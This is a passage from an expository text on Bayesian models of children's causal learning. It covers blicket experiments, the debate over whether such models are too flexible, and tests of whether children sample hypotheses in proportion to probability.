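Alternatively, we can keep r at 1/6 and change how the model turns belief into an answer. The model's odds that the block is a blicket are 6 to 5, while the children's answers split by about 6.7 to 1. Perhaps children exaggerate small differences in probability, in which case we can match their answers by raising the odds to a power of 10.4. Or perhaps they lean towards calling any block a blicket, in which case we can match them by multiplying the odds by 5.6.

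The table applies each repair to other judgments by four-year-olds who had learned that blickets were rare. The last column comes from the 2004 backwards blocking experiment. The other columns come from the experiment in which A and B set off the machine together, then A and C did.

| Assumption | Block from one successful pair | A, after both pairs | B and C, after both pairs | B, in backwards blocking |
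| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r = 1/6, answers in proportion to belief | 55% | 88% | 27% | 17% |
| r = 0.85 | 87% | 89% | 87% | 85% |
| r = 1/6, odds raised to the power 10.4 | 87% | over 99% | under 1% | under 1% |
| r = 1/6, odds multiplied by 5.6 | 87% | 98% | 67% | 53% |
| Four-year-olds | 87% | 87% | 63% and 50% | about 20% |

All three repairs match the 87 per cent, because each has one adjustable number and one target. With those numbers fixed, the higher prior and the exaggeration predict B and C badly. The lean towards "blicket" fits the same experiment quite well, but it predicts 53 per cent for backwards blocking, where the children's figure was about 20. A modeller can therefore match any single percentage by choosing new numbers for each result, but can't easily match all of these with the same numbers.

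### How the modellers replied

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, answered Bowers and Davis by distinguishing models from frameworks. A model makes specific claims about a task, so experiments can refute it. A framework is a set of tools for building models, and no single result refutes it, just as none would refute the germ theory of disease. Researchers should drop a framework if its models constantly need patching and rarely predict anything new.

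Sobel's work with three-year-olds shows how this standard might apply. He proposed that they don't expect blickets to work reliably, which changes the likelihoods and looks like an ad hoc fix. But the proposal also implied that they should do better with something they understand, and the Mr. Blicket experiment at least partly confirmed this new prediction.

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues also deny that Bayesian models have more adjustable parts than other kinds. They argue that Bayesian models seem more flexible because researchers have to state the priors and likelihoods openly. Non-Bayesian models also include parts chosen simply because they fit. For example, people recognise common words faster than rare ones, and the advantage depends on the logarithm of a word's frequency, so many of these models include a logarithm. Their argument is a fair defence against rival modellers, but it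 gives no reason to believe a model that fits only after adjustment.

They add that modellers aim to explain behaviour by identifying the problem it solves, and rarely set out to prove that people are optimal. Bowers and Davis (2012) replied that in practice researchers also treat a good fit as evidence for optimality. Frank (2013), who builds Bayesian models himself, acknowledged that claims of optimality strike many people as unfalsifiable because researchers rarely specify the problem and the model's assumptions independently.

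The replies to Jones and Love differ somewhat on what Bayesians claim. Chater, Goodman and colleagues, in *The imaginary fundamentalists*, say that nobody holds the position Jones and Love attacked, and that Bayesian researchers care a lot about how the mind computes. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues say that most of their models make no direct claims about mental processes. But Gopnik, in *Probabilistic models as theories of children's minds*, proposes that Bayesian inference is one of the mechanisms children use to learn. A claim about a mechanism needs more support than a match between a formula and a group's average, because the mechanism has to produce each child's answers.

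The modellers fared less well in the argument over choice rules. In *Relevant and Robust*, Goodman, Frank and colleagues (2015) replied to Marcus and Davis that their own research on communication had used the same rule throughout. Marcus and Davis conceded this in *Still searching for principles*, but pointed out that other Bayesian models assume that people give the most probable answer, the median, or answers in proportion to their probability. Two studies of how people predict a bouncing ball used different rules for very similar tasks.

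Marcus and Davis also returned to the squeaky balls, for which the model includes four hypotheses. They counted 43 that a baby might consider, all about equally plausible, and more than 7,500 models that a researcher could build from them. The count alone doesn't undermine the model's predictions, since many of the alternatives might predict the same behaviour. But if they do, we can't tell from the babies' behaviour which of those hypotheses the babies were considering.

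### A rule chosen in advance

The sampling hypothesis partly answers the complaint that a Bayesian model could fit whatever children do, because it specifies before the experiment how a child's beliefs produce her answers. A child whose posterior probability for red is 80 per cent should say red 80 per cent of the time. The main rival hypothesis is noisy maximising, in which she always aims for the most probable answer but sometimes makes a mistake.

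*Rational variability in children's causal inferences* examined whether four- and five-year-olds guess each colour in proportion to its probability or always try to choose the likelier one. In the first experiment, a bag held 20 red blocks and 5 blue ones. One block fell out and set off a toy, and 28 of 40 children guessed that it was red. That 70 per cent is close to the 80 per cent expected if children guess in proportion to probability, but children who always tried to choose red and made mistakes 30 per cent of the time would give the same figure. The next experiments therefore varied the mixture of blocks.

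| Share of the most common colour | Colours that could set off the toy | Children who named the most common one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 2 | 84% |
| 80% | 2 | 70% |
| 75% | 2 | 60% |
| 82% | 3 | 72% |
| 64% | 3 | 48% |

The drop from 84 to 60 per cent wasn't quite statistically significant, but the drop from 72 to 48 was. Denison and colleagues fitted both accounts to the data, allowing for some children who guessed. The results with two colours were about four times as probable under sampling as under noisy maximising, and those with three colours about seven times.

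This favours sampling, but only over a noisy maximiser who makes mistakes equally often with every mixture. A maximising child who misremembers the counts will make more mistakes when the colours are closer to equal. Denison and colleagues acknowledge that such a model might fit better, but they think this unlikely because the experimenter had reminded the children of the counts less than a minute earlier.

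Their experiment with two containers doesn't settle this either. When blue had a 65 per cent chance, 68 per cent of guesses were blue. When the experimenter poured all the blocks into one bag, so that red had a 64 per cent chance, 67 per cent of guesses were red. The children had clearly done more than count colours. But the noisy maximiser fitted to the earlier two-colour results would choose the more probable colour 71 per cent of the time in both cases, which is also close to what the children did.

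Asking the children how they decided was little help. One child said that red is the colour of hot lava, and only 6 per cent of the children's explanations mentioned the number of blocks.

### Thirty per cent of children, or 30 per cent of the time?

Different patterns of individual answers can also produce the same group average. If 30 per cent of children call a block a blicket, each child might have a 30 per cent chance of saying yes, or 30 per cent might always say yes and the rest never. Asking each child one question can't distinguish these possibilities, however many children take part, but asking each child three questions can if the answers are independent.

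| Times a child says yes, out of 3 | Every child says yes 30% of the time | 30% of children always say yes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 34% | 70% |
| 1 | 44% | 0% |
| 2 | 19% | 0% |
| 3 | 3% | 30% |

In their first experiment, Denison and colleagues had each child guess three times, counting the 20 red and 5 blue blocks again before each guess. Twenty children made all their guesses in one session of about nine minutes, and twenty others waited a week between guesses.

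| Guesses | Expected from independent sampling | Expected from fixed opinions | A week apart | In one session |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red, red, red | 10.2 | 16 | 10 | 1 |
| Red, blue, red | 2.6 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Blue, red, blue | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Blue, blue, blue | 0.2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Any other order | 6.4 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

Eight of the 20 children who waited a week changed their guess at least once, so fixed opinions can't explain the whole group. Sampling doesn't explain the whole group well either, because if all 20 had sampled independently, the chance of two or more saying blue every time would be about 1 in 90.

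The children tested in one session changed their guesses most, but independent sampling fit their answers worst, because 16 of the 20 switched colours every time. They may have taken the repeated question as a hint that their first answer was wrong, so a child who gives different answers is not necessarily sampling.

Measuring how much one guess predicts the next is more revealing. If children sample each guess independently, they should be equally likely to say red whatever they said last time. In the single session, they said red after 18 of 19 blue guesses and after only 4 of 21 red ones. With a week between guesses, they said red after 4 of 12 blue guesses and 21 of 28 red ones. Waiting weakened the dependence and changed its direction, from switching colors to repeating them.

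The reversal is interesting because the two explanations for repetition predict different effects of a longer wait between guesses. The tendency should fade if children repeat a guess because they remember making it, but persist if some children believe that blue is more likely. A third group with a month between guesses could help distinguish the two explanations.

Adults show a related effect. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked again either immediately or two weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses tended to be more accurate than either guess alone, and the benefit was larger after two weeks. We would expect this if people draw each guess from a range of possibilities and their guesses become more independent with time.

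### Keeping a guess or drawing another

Dependence between guesses can also show how a child samples. Bonawitz and colleagues studied a version of "win-stay, lose-shift" called "win-stay, lose-sample". For example, suppose again that box A holds 4 red balls and 1 white, box B holds 1 red and 4 white, and the two boxes are equally likely.

1. Each of 100 children draws a guess from the prior, so 50 guess A and 50 guess B.
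2. The experimenter draws a red ball. Each child keeps her guess with a probability equal to the likelihood of red under it, so 40 keep A and 10 keep B.
3. The other 50 draw a new guess from the posterior, which is now 80 per cent for A. Forty of them choose A and 10 choose B, making 80 for A and 20 for B in total.
4. The experimenter returns the ball and draws a white one from the same box. Sixteen of the 80 keep A and 16 of the 20 keep B. The posterior is now even, so the remaining 68 split equally, making 50 for each box.

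The group matches the correct posterior after every ball, as it would if every child drew a new guess each time, but here each child's guess depends on their earlier one. After the red ball, 96 per cent of the children who first guessed A say A, as do 64 per cent of those who first guessed B. If they all drew new guesses, both figures would be 80 per cent. Bonawitz and colleagues found this kind of dependence in preschoolers' guesses, which a group average would not have shown.

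The strategy saves effort because a child draws a new hypothesis only occasionally, but each new hypothesis still has to reflect everything she has seen. She could find one by guessing and testing until a guess passes, though that takes longer as the evidence accumulates.

Even if children do sample, some philosophers doubt that this supports a Bayesian account. Frederick Eberhardt and David Danks argued in 2011 that, under standard theories of rationality, a person should choose the best option every time. A child who samples sometimes chooses another option, so she is right less often than she could be. Researchers could adopt a looser idea of rationality that permits sampling, but according to a passage quoted in *Bayes and Marr and conceptual motivation* (2015), this "no longer distinguishes the Bayesian model uniquely".

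Denison and colleagues reply that children may care more about learning than about being right on each trial, and that trying less probable hypotheses helps them learn. This is plausible, but it adds another assumption about what children want. The better defence is that the sampling account makes predictions that can turn out wrong, as its prediction for the block from a single successful pair did.

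### Results that would count against a Bayesian account

Researchers can avoid choosing a prior just to fit the results by measuring it before the test. Griffiths and colleagues asked adults about untested pencils but didn't ask four-year-olds about untested blocks. If about 85 per cent of the children had called an untested block a blicket, the fitted prior would have revealed what they had learned from the training. If only 17 per cent had, the fitted prior could not have explained their test answers.

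Measuring the prior isn't always enough, because a model's other assumptions can also be wrong. In one study, Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum told adults that a friend's favourite line was, say, the fifth in a poem, and asked how long the poem was. They took the prior from the lengths of real poems, but assumed that a favourite line was equally likely to come from anywhere in a poem. Marcus and Davis checked a collection of favourite passages and found that most came from the beginning or end, which would change the predictions considerably. In studies of children, researchers also need to check whether the children think a machine can fail, or that an experimenter is choosing balls on purpose.

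When a Bayesian model's predictions fail, it is harder to adjust the model to fit individual children than to fit group averages. The studies of pupil dilation and Leahy and colleagues' cushion games both tested predictions about individuals. If a Bayesian model used a child's first few answers to set her prior, then predicted the rest no better than the group average did, it would have failed as an account of that child.

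A fair test also needs a specific rival model that makes its own predictions. Griffiths and colleagues considered one called ΔP, which measures a cause's strength as the probability of the effect with the cause minus its probability without it. In backwards blocking, the machine goes every time B is on it and also when A is on it alone, so B's strength is 1 − 1 = 0, however common blickets are. But when blickets were common, four-year-olds called B a blicket about 80 per cent of the time, which counts against ΔP much more clearly than against a vague claim that children use association.

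Griffiths, Chater and colleagues argue that some comparisons are unnecessary, because an account of what a system achieves and an account of how it works can both be right. A physicist's theory of flight is compatible with a biologist's description of a wing. Similarly, a child's mind might approximate Bayes's rule through association. But where the Bayesian and associative accounts predict different answers, as they do for some blocks in the AB and AC experiment, at least one must be wrong about what children do.

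The most useful predictions are those that no choice of prior can change. For any base rate between 0 and 1, the Bayesian model of that experiment makes A more likely to be a blicket than a block from a single successful pair, and makes that block more likely to be one than B or C. Changing the rule for answering can't reverse this order, as long as children say "blicket" more often when a blicket is more probable. The four-year-olds accepted A and the single-pair blocks equally often, but only sixteen children were tested. At the better-fitting base rate of 0.46, the model predicts 80 per cent for A and 65 per cent for a single-pair block. If each child judged only one block, an experimenter would need about 135 children in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference.
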